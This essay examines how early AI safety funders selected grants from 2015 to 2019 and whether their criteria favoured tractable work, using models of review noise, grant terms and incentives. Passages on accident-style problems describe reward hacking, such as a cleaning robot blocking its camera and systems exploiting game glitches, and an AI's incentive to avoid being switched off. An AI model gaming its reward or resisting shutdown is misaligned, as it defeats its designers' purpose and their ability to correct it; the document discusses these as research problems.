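# How early AI safety funders chose their grants, 2015 to 2019, and whether their criteria favored tractable problems

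## What early AI safety funders were choosing between

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. Some of it concerns machine learning systems already in use, and some concerns whether people could control systems that may one day surpass them at most kinds of thinking. In 2014 hardly anyone worked full time on controlling such advanced systems. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put the field's 2014 spending at $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Spending rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, with $10.5 million forecast for 2017. These estimates cover only groups that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines.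 They leave out mainstream computer science that might also help, such as work on proving software correct.

In a field that small, a few donors could largely settle which problems researchers could afford to study.

### Who had the money

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, ran the first open competition for AI safety grants. Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the institute in January 2015. That July, it announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants (Kumar 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). About $6 million came from Musk's pledge and the remaining $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, whose staff had followed the applications and judged that there were more good proposals than the budget could cover. A second competition in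 2018 awarded ten grants worth $2 million from the same pledge (Conn 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*).

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, soon became by far the largest funder. It was renamed Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, but it made the grants of this period under its older name. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical study of 107 of its grants, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021 and found a rise of about $9 million a year. Working back from the study's 2025 forecast and removing its assumed inflation gives trend estimates, not actual totals, of roughly $3 million for 2015 and roughly $40 million for 2019. The line accounts for only 42% of the variation between years, because one large multi-year grant can dominate a year's total.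 Not all the money went to technical research. By Open Philanthropy's own account, its largest recommendation of 2019 was a five-year grant to launch a policy center at Georgetown University.

The Long-Term Future Fund is a pooled fund within effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where money and effort do the most good. It began making grants in 2017. Its median AI safety grant has been about $25,000, compared with about $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, a size suited to one person working alone. By about the end of 2023, the fund had given away about $20 million across all its causes, half of it for AI safety. A third of the $20 million went out in 2023 alone, so its AI safety spending before 2020 was probably a few million dollars at most.

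### Accident-style problems

An accident-style problem is a way a machine learning system can cause unintended harm that researchers can show and measure in existing systems. The standard list comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016), which describes five such problems, using a fictional office-cleaning robot for its examples. The paper defines an accident as unintended harmful behavior that results from poor design, and it sorts the problems by where the design goes wrong. The six researchers who wrote it worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and the first author, Dario Amodei, was already advising Open Philanthropy on grants.

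| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and ignores everything else in the environment | It knocks over a vase because that route is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its purpose | It covers a mess with something it cannot see through |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | It must tell a stray candy wrapper from a stray cellphone without asking every time |
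| Safe exploration | The system tries out actions in order to learn, and some do lasting damage | It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike those of its training | It applies office habits on a factory floor |

Reward hacking shows why problems of this kind are well suited to experiments. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Suppose a robot in an office with ten messes loses one point every minute for each mess its camera registers. If it cleans one mess a minute, it loses nine points in the first minute, eight in the second, and 45 in total. If it blocks its camera at the start, it loses none. Training that favors higher scores will favor blocking the camera, which leaves all ten messes in place. An experimenter can count the messes, compare the count with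 the score, change the training method and count again.

AI systems had already been found to score well without doing the intended task. Amodei and colleagues cited a program that imitated evolution to design a circuit for keeping time, but instead produced a radio that picked up regular emissions from a nearby computer. They also noted that reinforcement learning systems had exploited glitches to win video games. Some obvious fixes fail even in theory. For example, capping the total reward would not stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no dirt, because it could still earn a perfect score within the cap. Amodei and colleagues proposed first experiments for several of the problems on their list and described the whole list as ready for immediate work.

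### Conceptual alignment work

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Conceptual alignment research produces definitions, formal frameworks or arguments about advanced AI, rather than measured improvements in existing systems. The largest body of such work in these years was agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical program on how an ideal reasoner should handle logic, self-reference and decisions. One of its central topics was logical uncertainty, which concerns how to assign a probability to a mathematical claim that one cannot yet prove or refute. Open Philanthropy later sent MIRI papers on that subject to outside reviewers.

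*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explained the problem by contrasting two reasons someone might not know what a computer will output. In the first case, the computer's input depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen. Finding out how the coin landed requires looking at it, and ordinary probability theory gives the rule for revising beliefs afterwards. In the second case, the computer is working out the 87,653rd digit of π. The answer already follows from what the reasoner knows, so they need to calculate rather than observe.

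A sensible person who has not done the calculation would give a 10% chance that the digit is a 7, but ordinary probability theory allows only 0 or 1. Under the theory, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In formal logic, any true statement of arithmetic follows from any other, so if the digit is in fact a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7". The claim about the digit must then be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which is certain. If the digit is something else, the same argument makes it certain that it is not a 7. The theory therefore can't represent the uncertainty of someone who hasn't finished the calculation.

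*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes logical uncertainty as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs. This matters for AI because every real machine has this uncertainty. The paper shows how it undermines a standard defense of probability theory, which says that a person whose beliefs break the rules will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But anyone who has worked out more of the consequences can set the same trap for a reasoner who has merely thought less. Human mathematicians get along well enough despite being vulnerable to such bets. If immunity to bad bets isn't what makes reasoning about unproved mathematics good, it is unclear what does.

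Garrabrant and colleagues offered a partial answer that treats reasoning as a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability. Roughly, the requirement is that no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents for successive digits. A trader who sold every share would collect 50 cents each time and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, so the profits would grow without limit. The price therefore has to settle near 10 cents. The group gave an algorithm that meets the requirement and proved that the requirement implies many other good properties.

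"Logical Induction" called its result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes resources, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. More awkwardly for a funder, the paper said it was not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution to logical uncertainty, which is why researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have. A referee can check the proofs, but whether the theorem brings anyone closer to safe AI depends on an argument about machines that do not exist.

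### Where the two kinds overlap

Researchers drew this contrast at the time. Amodei and colleagues wrote that MIRI had studied some of the same issues "at a more philosophical level", with little application to modern machine learning, and contrasted this with their own empirical focus. But several problems belong to both categories, and some have moved from one to the other.

Impact measures are attempts to penalize an AI system for changing its surroundings more than its task requires. The penalty needs a definition of change, and finding one is conceptual work. The simplest definition is the distance between the present state of the world and the starting state, but Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a system with that penalty would resist every change, including those that other people make. A better definition compares the world with what it would have been had the system done nothing.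 But doing nothing can itself cause harm, for example when a robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. These steps are all argument, whereas the experiment they proposed next is ordinary machine learning, in which researchers put vases at random in a simulated room and count how many the system breaks. By 2020 there was an experimental literature to draw on, and *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, published that year, cites both the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and purpose-built test environments.

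Corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off, followed a similar path. A system that scores points for finishing a task scores fewer if somebody stops it, so it can have an incentive to avoid being stopped. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned this puzzle into a test on a small grid of squares, alongside tests for side effects and reward gaming. Two existing algorithms learned to collect the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward didn't fully capture the designer's purpose. The researchers had expected this because neither algorithm had a mechanism for handling the problem. Even the literature on reward hacking was mostly theoretical before 2016.

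A label given to a problem in 2015 may not fit it in 2020, and a tally of grants by type will depend on which category the borderline projects go in. A finding is weak if it reverses when work on impact measures is moved to another category.

### The question

A tractable problem is one on which people can make progress with the methods and time they have. An intractable problem can still be important. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written when he led Open Philanthropy's research into causes, listed importance, neglectedness and tractability as three separate criteria. The Future of Life Institute's request for proposals, a public call stating what it would fund and how it would judge applications, was titled *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) and asked reviewers to weigh the likelihood of success multiplied by the importance of succeeding. Under that rule,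 a project with a 5% chance of a result worth 100 units (an expected value of 5) beats one with an 80% chance of a result worth 5 units (an expected value of 4). Favoring tractable work is therefore a mistake only when a funder gives ease of progress, or ease of evaluation, more weight than its purposes justify.

The funders' purposes were broad. The Future of Life Institute gave priority to research aimed at keeping AI beneficial even if it came to greatly exceed current capabilities, and it accepted work on near-term problems that were likely first steps toward that end. It also wanted to fund speculative or unfashionable work that would otherwise go undone. Open Philanthropy wrote of the 2015 round that it was too early to be confident about which directions would matter, and that it hoped to widen the range of approaches. These statements imply that conceptual work should have been considered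 fairly, though they don't specify what share of the funding it should have received.

The question is whether the funders' selection rules reduced the share of conceptual work below what their own goals implied. A small share alone does not show that they did, because two other causes would produce the same result.

Funders could choose only among the proposals they received, and few people were in a position to write good conceptual ones. At the end of 2016 MIRI was the largest technical safety group in the world, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it had seven research fellows. Scarcity also affected work on deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI. Open Philanthropy thought such work was somewhat under-represented among the 2015 awards, perhaps in part because some strong applicants had withdrawn.

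The other is a reasoned judgment that conceptual work was less useful. Amodei and colleagues argued that discussion of extreme scenarios tends toward imprecise speculation, while empirical work on practical problems would probably help against many risks, near and distant. A funder could accept that argument, or could value conceptual work and still prefer to spend the next dollar elsewhere. In early 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism described MIRI's agenda as still the largest coherent research project in the field, and for the sake of diversity it wanted more senior researchers to take up the "Concrete Problems" agenda and others. On that view, funding work on accident-style problems helped balance a field that leaned toward conceptual work.

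Telling these explanations apart requires knowing what the funders rejected as well as what they funded. For the 2015 competition, evidence about the rejections is mostly unavailable because Open Philanthropy could not share the rejected proposals.

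## How a selection rule can favor tractable projects

Without the rejected proposals, outsiders can't check directly whether the 2015 reviewers turned away good conceptual work. They can test this indirectly, because different selection rules favor different projects and leave different evidence in the documents. A funder can select against conceptual work without disliking it. Reviewers may judge some kinds of work less accurately than others, grants may end before slow work has produced anything, and funders may reward the output they can count and neglect the rest.

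### Noisy evaluation

A proposal is legible if an outsider has the time and knowledge to evaluate it. Most machine learning researchers could assess a plan to stop a simulated robot from breaking vases. Far fewer could assess a plan to define good reasoning about unproved mathematics, and their scores for it would probably vary more widely around its true worth.

Suppose the true values of legible and conceptual proposals follow the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of each kind are worth between 2 and 8. A reviewer's score, on a scale with no upper limit, is the true value plus a random error. The error averages zero for both kinds, but its standard deviation is 1 for legible proposals and 6 for conceptual ones.

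A funder who took these scores at face value would make predictable mistakes. Some high scores go to good proposals and some to lucky ones, and luck plays a larger part when the scores are noisier. The best estimate of a proposal's value therefore lies between its score and the average for its group:

estimate = 5 + k × (score − 5)

Here k is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so k is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for legible work and 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 for conceptual work. A score of 10 implies a value of 9.5 for a legible proposal and only 6 for a conceptual one.

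Suppose the funder supports every proposal with an estimated value of at least 7.7, which requires a score of at least 8 for a legible proposal and 18.5 for a conceptual one. The standard deviation is about 3.2 (the square root of 10) for legible scores and about 6.7 (the square root of 45) for conceptual scores. The funder would therefore support about 17% of legible proposals and about 2% of conceptual ones, even though 18% of the proposals in each group are truly worth 7.7 or more.

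The panel made no error in discounting the noisy scores, since doing so gets the most value out of the information available. If it had funded every proposal that scored above 8, regardless of kind, it would have passed 33% of the conceptual proposals, about twice the rate for legible ones. But those conceptual projects would have been worth 6.5 on average, compared with 9.2 for the legible ones. The panel cannot tell which 18 of the 100 conceptual proposals are the good ones.

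Whether the rule favors legible proposals also depends on how selective the funder is. If the bar were 4, which is below the average value, 77% of conceptual proposals would pass, compared with 64% of legible ones, because noisy scores give the panel little reason to think any proposal is especially bad. The 2015 competition funded roughly one applicant in eight, which is selective enough for noisy scores to put conceptual proposals at a disadvantage.

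Better evaluation would raise k. If the funder averages four independent reviewers, the standard deviation of the error falls from 6 to 3, k rises to 0.5, and about 10% of conceptual proposals pass. The funder would need 36 reviewers per proposal to match the legible group. This works only if the reviewers' errors are independent, because averaging doesn't remove a misconception they all share.

A funder could instead award prizes for finished work. Judging a completed framework should be easier than judging a proposal for one, and if the error fell to 2, about 14% of conceptual projects would clear the same bar. But researchers would have to pay their own costs until they finished, which suits people who already have salaries. Some conceptual results also stay hard to value after publication, as logical induction did.

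A funder can deliberately diversify by setting money aside for conceptual projects despite the noise. If it took the top 17% of each group, the conceptual projects it supported would have an average estimated value of 7.0, and the weakest would be at about 6.3. Every legible project they displaced would have had an estimate of at least 7.7. The policy therefore makes sense only if variety has value of its own, for instance because nobody knows which approach will work or because each further project of the same kind adds less than the one before. Open Philanthropy had a reason of this kind in 2015, when it hoped to widen the range of approaches.

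If noisy evaluation shaped the AI safety portfolios, we would expect funders to have rejected applicants proposing conceptual work more often than applicants with legible plans. The conceptual applicants they did fund should have had exceptional scores, or reputations that gave the funder other information. The gap in rejection rates should be smaller where funders spent more on evaluation, and should not depend on the length of the grants.

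### What reviewers do with unfamiliar work

Most research funders rely on peer review, in which specialists in a field judge proposals, usually anonymously. Researchers who study peer review use "reliability" to mean the share of score variance that comes from the proposals, which is k in the example. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. Average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Earlier studies it cites put the reliability of a single reviewer at 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund.

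By these standards, 0.2 is an ordinary figure for one reviewer in any field, and 0.9 is much better than funders usually achieve. If legible work were at the top of the Norwegian range and conceptual work at the bottom, 13% of legible proposals and 10% of conceptual ones would pass the bar of 7.7, instead of 17% and 2%. The large gap in the example depends on a large difference in noise, and none of these studies measured that difference for AI safety.

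Reviewers don't necessarily disagree more about work that is harder to measure. The Austrian study of 23,414 ratings found higher reliability in the humanities than in the biosciences. But reliability measures agreement, not accuracy. Reviewers could agree about the quality of an argument and all be wrong about whether it will help anyone build safe AI.

The best experimental evidence on novel proposals comes from medicine. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with a US medical school that was inviting short proposals for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers from inside and outside the field and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The evaluators gave 2,130 scores for likely impact, on a scale from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written the proposals or who else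 was scoring them.

To measure novelty, the team listed the standard medical keywords for each proposal and counted how many pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. In a model fitted to the 689 scores with full applicant data, the most novel proposal scored 2.67 points (about one standard deviation of all the scores) lower than the least novel one, other things being equal. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the drop. Among the least novel proposals, a little more novelty raised scores.

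Boudreau and colleagues found that highly novel proposals received lower scores on average, with no difference in spread. In the worked example, by contrast, conceptual and legible proposals have the same average score and differ only in spread. Boudreau and colleagues concluded that evaluators probably misconstrue ideas far outside established knowledge, a bias that averaging more opinions would not remove. But they could randomize only who read a proposal, not how novel it was, and they could not rule out that very novel projects have lower expected results.

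Other evidence on whether reviewers disagree more about novel ideas is mixed. *Choose Your Moments*, an experiment with active biomedical researchers, starts from the premise that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, and that simple averages therefore put them at a disadvantage. But Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about equally at all levels of novelty.

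The medical experiment's findings apply only partly to AI safety, because a conceptual proposal need not be novel in this sense. Philosophers had written about decisions and self-reference for decades before 2015, while some of the experiments that Amodei and colleagues proposed combined subjects that few people had put together. If reviewers penalized novelty itself, both conceptual and experimental proposals could have suffered.

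A second effect in the same experiment would have helped conceptual applicants. Evaluators with no publications on endocrine disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had published on it, apparently because the experts saw more flaws. On a finer measure of the distance between evaluator and proposal, the farthest evaluators scored proposals about one point higher than the closest. This suggests that a machine learning researcher might give a proposal in mathematical logic a higher score than a logician would. But the evaluators were all medical researchers, and Boudreau and colleagues warned that they had not studied larger distances between fields.

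Wang tested a popular remedy, letting one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest, which is meant to protect unusual work that might lose out when scores are averaged. He used 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. He worked out which of them each rule would have selected if the conference had accepted 10% more papers, then compared how often those papers were later cited. Papers with one unusually strong supporter did about as well as papers drawn by lottery. Papers with the highest average scores ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those with a lone supporter.

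This study is the closest of the group in subject to AI safety, and it suggests that a lone champion's support often reflects noise. Its test is also biased against papers with few readers, because a paper that clarified a concept for a few dozen specialists would collect few citations and count as a bad choice.

Diversification has a somewhat better record. Between 2013 and 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany let a jury choose some of its projects and drew others by lottery from proposals that had passed a scientific check. According to *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems*, the scheme produced a more diverse group of grantees, and the two sets of projects did not differ on standard measures such as publications and patent applications. Wang also describes how the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute used stimulus money to fund 165 grants that its ranking would otherwise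 have rejected. Their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 grants above the funding cutoff. Both results suggest that a funder loses little measurable output by setting aside some money for proposals that its usual ranking would pass over, though neither shows that the work funded this way was equally valuable.

### Short terms

Even a funder that chooses well can end up with tractable work if its grants are too short for less tractable projects to produce results. Suppose an unfinished project has the same chance of producing its result in the next month, however long it has already run. If the average wait is m years, the chance of a result within t years is 1 − e^(−t/m).

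| Length of grant | Average wait of 1 year | Average wait of 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63% | 18% |
| 3 years | 95% | 45% |
| 5 years | 99% | 63% |

A funder who counts only the results that arrive during the grant will prefer the fast project unless the slow project's result is worth enough to make up for the delay. It must be worth 3.5 times as much with a one-year grant, and still 2.1 times as much with a three-year grant.

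Renewals widen the gap. If researchers must show a new result every year to keep their funding, 40% of those on fast projects pass two annual reviews, compared with about 3% of those on slow ones. Over time, this selects among researchers as well as projects, as critics of the field later described.

Short grants have an advantage, because a funder usually can't tell a slow project from a hopeless one. A lack of results after a year is some evidence that a project is hopeless, and a short grant limits the loss if it is. But short grants can also end funding for projects that are merely slow, even though in the model a slow project with no results after a year has the same prospects as on the day it began.

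If short grant terms were shaping AI safety research, conceptual work should make up a larger share of long grants than of short ones, and the difference should be greatest where renewal depended on results. Applicants would also adapt by proposing projects they could finish within the term. However, conceptual work is not reliably slower than empirical work, since a philosopher may finish an argument in a month and a large experiment may take years.

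*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, with similar scientists who relied on the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The typical NIH grant lasted three to five years, paid for a specific project, and was hard to renew after a failure. The institute usually appointed people for five years, let them change direction, and gave those it dropped two more years of funding. Its first review was lenient, with about 16% of investigators losing their posts, and a strong publication record made no clear difference to renewal until the second review.

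The study followed 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues excluded people with no close counterpart in the other group, weighted the rest to make the groups comparable, and measured how each scientist's output changed. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The institute's scientists also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier paper, as one would expect from people taking bigger risks. Their research topics changed more as well.

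The two groups' output began to diverge only four to five years after appointment. An evaluation at year three would have shown no benefit, and a funder who ended the program because of it would have done so one or two years before the benefit appeared.

Similar terms would plausibly have an effect in the same direction in AI safety, but probably not of the same size. The institute did not appoint people at random, and Azoulay and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of its terms from the effects of its money and its skill in spotting talent. It also chose scientists who had already run successful laboratories. Few people had a comparable record in AI safety in 2015, so a funder offering five years of freedom would have known much less about the people it was trusting.

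Short, project-based grants can also give researchers more freedom than their terms suggest. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money and spent nearly all his effort on the third. It worked within four years, the NIH renewed the grant, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the research. By his own account, he would have lost his NIH funding if he had not obtained strong data in time.

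### Risk at renewal

Reviewers deciding whether to renew a grant can see what the money has already produced, which they can't do with a first application. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) examines 103,164 funding cycles of the standard NIH research grant between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which the NIH renewed. It compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth on four measures of risk, after adjusting for differences between investigators, institutions and grants.

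| What counts as risk | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|
| A wide gap in citations between a grant's most and least successful papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| Papers that later researchers cite without citing the earlier work behind them | 11.1 points lower |
| Topics that are new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics that no other funded scientist in the same review group is studying | 4.0 points lower |

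The penalty was generally larger for new investigators, whose prospects reviewers know least about. It was also larger for more novel research on two of the four measures. Among grants that won renewal, the riskier ones generally produced papers that patents cited more often. Azoulay and Greenblatt read this as a sign that panels set too high a bar for risky work.

Novelty itself raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it. This seems to contradict the experiment on endocrine disease, which used a similar keyword-based measure. Timing may explain the difference. The medical evaluators were reading about untried ideas, whereas NIH panels could see papers that the novel work had already produced. If so, this supports judging conceptual work after it has been done. But the NIH study included only grants that had already won funding once, so the most novel ideas may have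 been rejected before they could enter the data.

The results are correlations, and the measures are imperfect. Azoulay and Greenblatt define risk taking as a choice a scientist makes in advance, but they infer it from the results of the previous grant. A project with one famous paper and one that nobody cited looks risky, but it has also partly failed, and a panel that declined to renew it may have been responding to the failure rather than to the risk. Public data did not show who had applied for renewal, so some scientists whose grants were not renewed may never have applied.

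For AI safety, the findings apply most directly to grantees who applied for further funding. The new-investigator result is relevant because the field was young and many applicants had no record in it. The penalty for new topics persisted even when the original proposal had announced the change. AI safety funders wanted established researchers to move into a new subject, but scientists used to NIH-style review had learned that such moves could hurt their chances of funding.

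### Countable output

Funders also influence what researchers do after the award. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed the general problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Paying more for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others. If the employer can't measure an important task, a fixed salary can work better than any bonus.

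Suppose a researcher works 50 weeks a year and enjoys experiments and conceptual work equally. The funder gets 2 units of value from a week of experiments and 3 from a week spent clarifying a concept. On a fixed salary, the researcher splits the year evenly and produces 125 units. Now suppose the funder renews the grant based on the number of papers, and only experiments yield papers. The researcher spends all 50 weeks on experiments and publishes more papers, but produces only 100 units of value.

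The example assumes that researchers respond to the reward. Someone who cares a great deal about a conceptual question may pursue it anyway, as Capecchi did with gene targeting, but few people can do so for long if their salary depends on other work.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute tried to limit this effect by asking investigators to submit only their five most notable papers from the past five years, at a time when they were publishing about 29 each. Investigators therefore had little to gain from publishing more than five. Azoulay and colleagues noted that the institute's scientists published no more papers per dollar than researchers funded by the NIH, even though they produced far more of the most-cited ones. A funder that judged programs by papers per dollar would have missed this advantage.

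Counting publications would affect some kinds of conceptual work more than others. Agent foundations research produces theorems, which can become papers as easily as experiments can. Deconfusion research would be affected most. It tries to make a vague concept clear enough to reason about before anyone attempts a solution, so a year of work may yield a better question but no publications.

If countable output mattered in AI safety funding, the evidence should be in what the programs asked grantees to deliver and report, and in what the grantees then did. Grantees funded for conceptual projects would shift toward work that produced papers. A tally of awards by topic would not show this shift, because it would happen after the award.

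## The Future of Life Institute's grant competitions of 2015 and 2018

The Future of Life Institute opened its first competition on January 22, 2015, a week after it announced Musk's pledge. According to *Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016), first proposals were due by March 1 and full proposals by May 17, with an announcement scheduled for July 1 and grants starting September 1.

Applicants for research project grants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words, a rough budget and the lead researcher's CV. A panel assembled by the institute read the summaries and invited some applicants to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages. The institute then sent the full proposals to outside specialists, whose identities it kept confidential, and convened a panel of scientists to rank the proposals. The ranking decided who won, though the panel could also adjust budgets. Applicants who wanted to set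 up a center for AI policy could ask for a larger grant and write up to 20 pages.

The Future of Life Institute modeled its selection process on that of the major US science agencies. According to its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), the outside reviewers in the first round were experts in AI, law and economics, mostly professors, with some people from industry. The institute did not mention any mathematicians or philosophers, though some AI professors work on logic. Applicants did not need academic credentials or earlier publications on the subject, which helped people outside universities, including many of those doing conceptual work.

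### What the criteria rewarded

The institute asked reviewers to estimate each project's benefit per dollar and listed eight things to consider.

| Criterion | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Intellectual merit, rigor and originality | Little either way, since a proof can be as rigorous as an experiment |
| Likelihood of success multiplied by importance | No preference for easy work, since a large payoff can make up for poor odds |
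| Chance of opening new lines of inquiry | Favors exploratory work, including conceptual work |
| Feasibility in the time available | Favors tractable work |
| Qualifications of the investigator and team | Favors people with a record in an established field |
| Part the grant may play in a career | Little either way |
| Cost effectiveness | Mixed, since theory is cheap but its return is hard to estimate |
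| Outreach and dissemination | Slightly favors work that is easy to explain |

The Future of Life Institute gave no weights for its criteria, so their effect depended on how each reviewer combined them. Simply adding up scores works strongly against risky projects, because a low chance of success counts under both the second and fourth criteria. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of a large result beat an 80% chance of a small one by 5 units of expected value to 4. If a reviewer also marked feasibility out of ten, gave the risky project 0.5 and the safe one 8, and added this to the expected value, the safe project would win by 12 to 5.5. A reviewer who treated the eight criteria as reminders and made one overall estimate of benefit would have counted the chance of success only once. The institute showed the panel's written reports to Open Philanthropy but did not publish them, so outsiders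 can't tell how reviewers combined the criteria.

The institute also advised applicants to list what they would produce (papers, algorithms, software or events) and in which year. This is easiest for someone planning a series of experiments. A mathematician can promise papers on a problem without knowing whether they will contain a solution. Someone doing deconfusion research may not know which question the work will answer.

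Other parts of the call favored the opposite kind of work. The institute gave priority to AI far beyond current capabilities, and wrote that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, or corporate research budgets. Reviewers who applied this rule strictly would have marked down a well-designed experiment on present-day machine learning if an existing agency was likely to pay for it. As written, the call was more open to conceptual work than the science agencies whose procedure it copied. The main risks to such work were the requirements for feasibility and yearly deliverables, and reviewers' habits.

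### The money and its terms

A condition on Musk's donation influenced the length of the grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published by the charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, explains that the institute had to spend the $6 million at $2 million a year for three years. Because the grants were all due to start together, one-year projects would use some of the first year's money and leave the same amount unspent in each of the next two years. If they took $200,000 of the first $2 million, for example, $400,000 would later go unspent.

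Open Philanthropy helped with this in two ways. Howie Lempel, its program officer for global catastrophic risks, redesigned budgets so that some shorter projects could draw on all three years of Musk's money. Open Philanthropy also contributed $1,186,000, which could pay for short projects directly.

Open Philanthropy had not committed this money at the start. Lempel and Amodei, who also sat on the review panel, read the first-round proposals, and in May Open Philanthropy then told the institute to expect at least $1 million. Its staff attended the panel's final meeting in late June and chose an amount that would cover every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest. They were pleased with the applications, although they found significantly fewer very strong ones in the first round than they had expected from the institute's poll of reviewers.

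The call advertised project grants of $100,000 to $500,000. But after the first round, the institute told finalists, on the advice of its AI reviewers, that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants complained to Open Philanthropy that so little money hardly justified writing a long proposal. GiveWell suggested that this pressure to request less may have contributed to the withdrawals, and so to the shortage of deep learning projects among the winners.

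Small budgets limit researchers who need engineers and computers more than they limit those who need only a salary. The institute also ruled out paying for capital-intensive equipment or computing facilities. Both limits probably favored theory over large experiments.

Many of the winning projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). The figure surprised Open Philanthropy's staff, who would have expected a single graduate student to cost more. The advice to finalists probably lowered it, and spreading one- or two-year projects over three years may have as well. A three-year grant in this round therefore did not always reflect a decision to give slow research more time.

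The three years of funding were not guaranteed either. Because of the way its own funding was structured, the institute paid multi-year grants as consecutive one-year grants. A committee reviewed each project annually and could renew, cut, increase or end its funding. The institute warned that the yearly report was not a formality and that some grants would probably end early. Grantees told Open Philanthropy that true multi-year grants would have made it easier to plan their work, hire people and get their universities to approve those plans. Open Philanthropy agreed, but called this a minor lesson that didn't change its view of the competition.

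Annual reviews could matter more for slow research. In the earlier model, where a project loses its funding after any year without a result, only about 3% of slow projects survive two reviews. The institute's test was much milder because it required satisfactory progress, not a finished result. Open Philanthropy's update discusses projects that had fallen behind but does not mention any grant that ended early. The clearest drawback was uncertainty. A researcher who can promise a postdoc only one year of salary has a reason to choose a project that fits into one year.

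### What the panel funded

The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* gives the total for the 37 teams as $7.1 million, or about $190,000 each on average. The institute's web page of project summaries, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million and does not explain the difference.

Several winners proposed work on preventing accidents. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University studied how a learning system can detect situations its designers didn't anticipate, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help. Another team wanted to train systems to perform acceptably in the worst of a range of plausible conditions, rather than well in the expected ones, and to give them a fallback when their assumptions failed. A third group worked on the inability of planning programs to tell good side effects from bad ones. All three projects resemble entries on the list that Amodei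 and colleagues published a year later.

The panel also funded agent foundations. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received a grant to build toy models and formal theories of well-behaved agents. One part of the project concerned corrigibility. Another concerned agents that are part of the world they reason about, whereas standard theory treats the agent as separate from its environment. The team also hoped to start on what it called ontology identification. If a designer writes a goal in terms of people and objects, but the machine comes to describe the world differently, perhaps as particles, the machine needs a way to find the people and objects in its own description. Otherwise, the goal no longer refers to anything.

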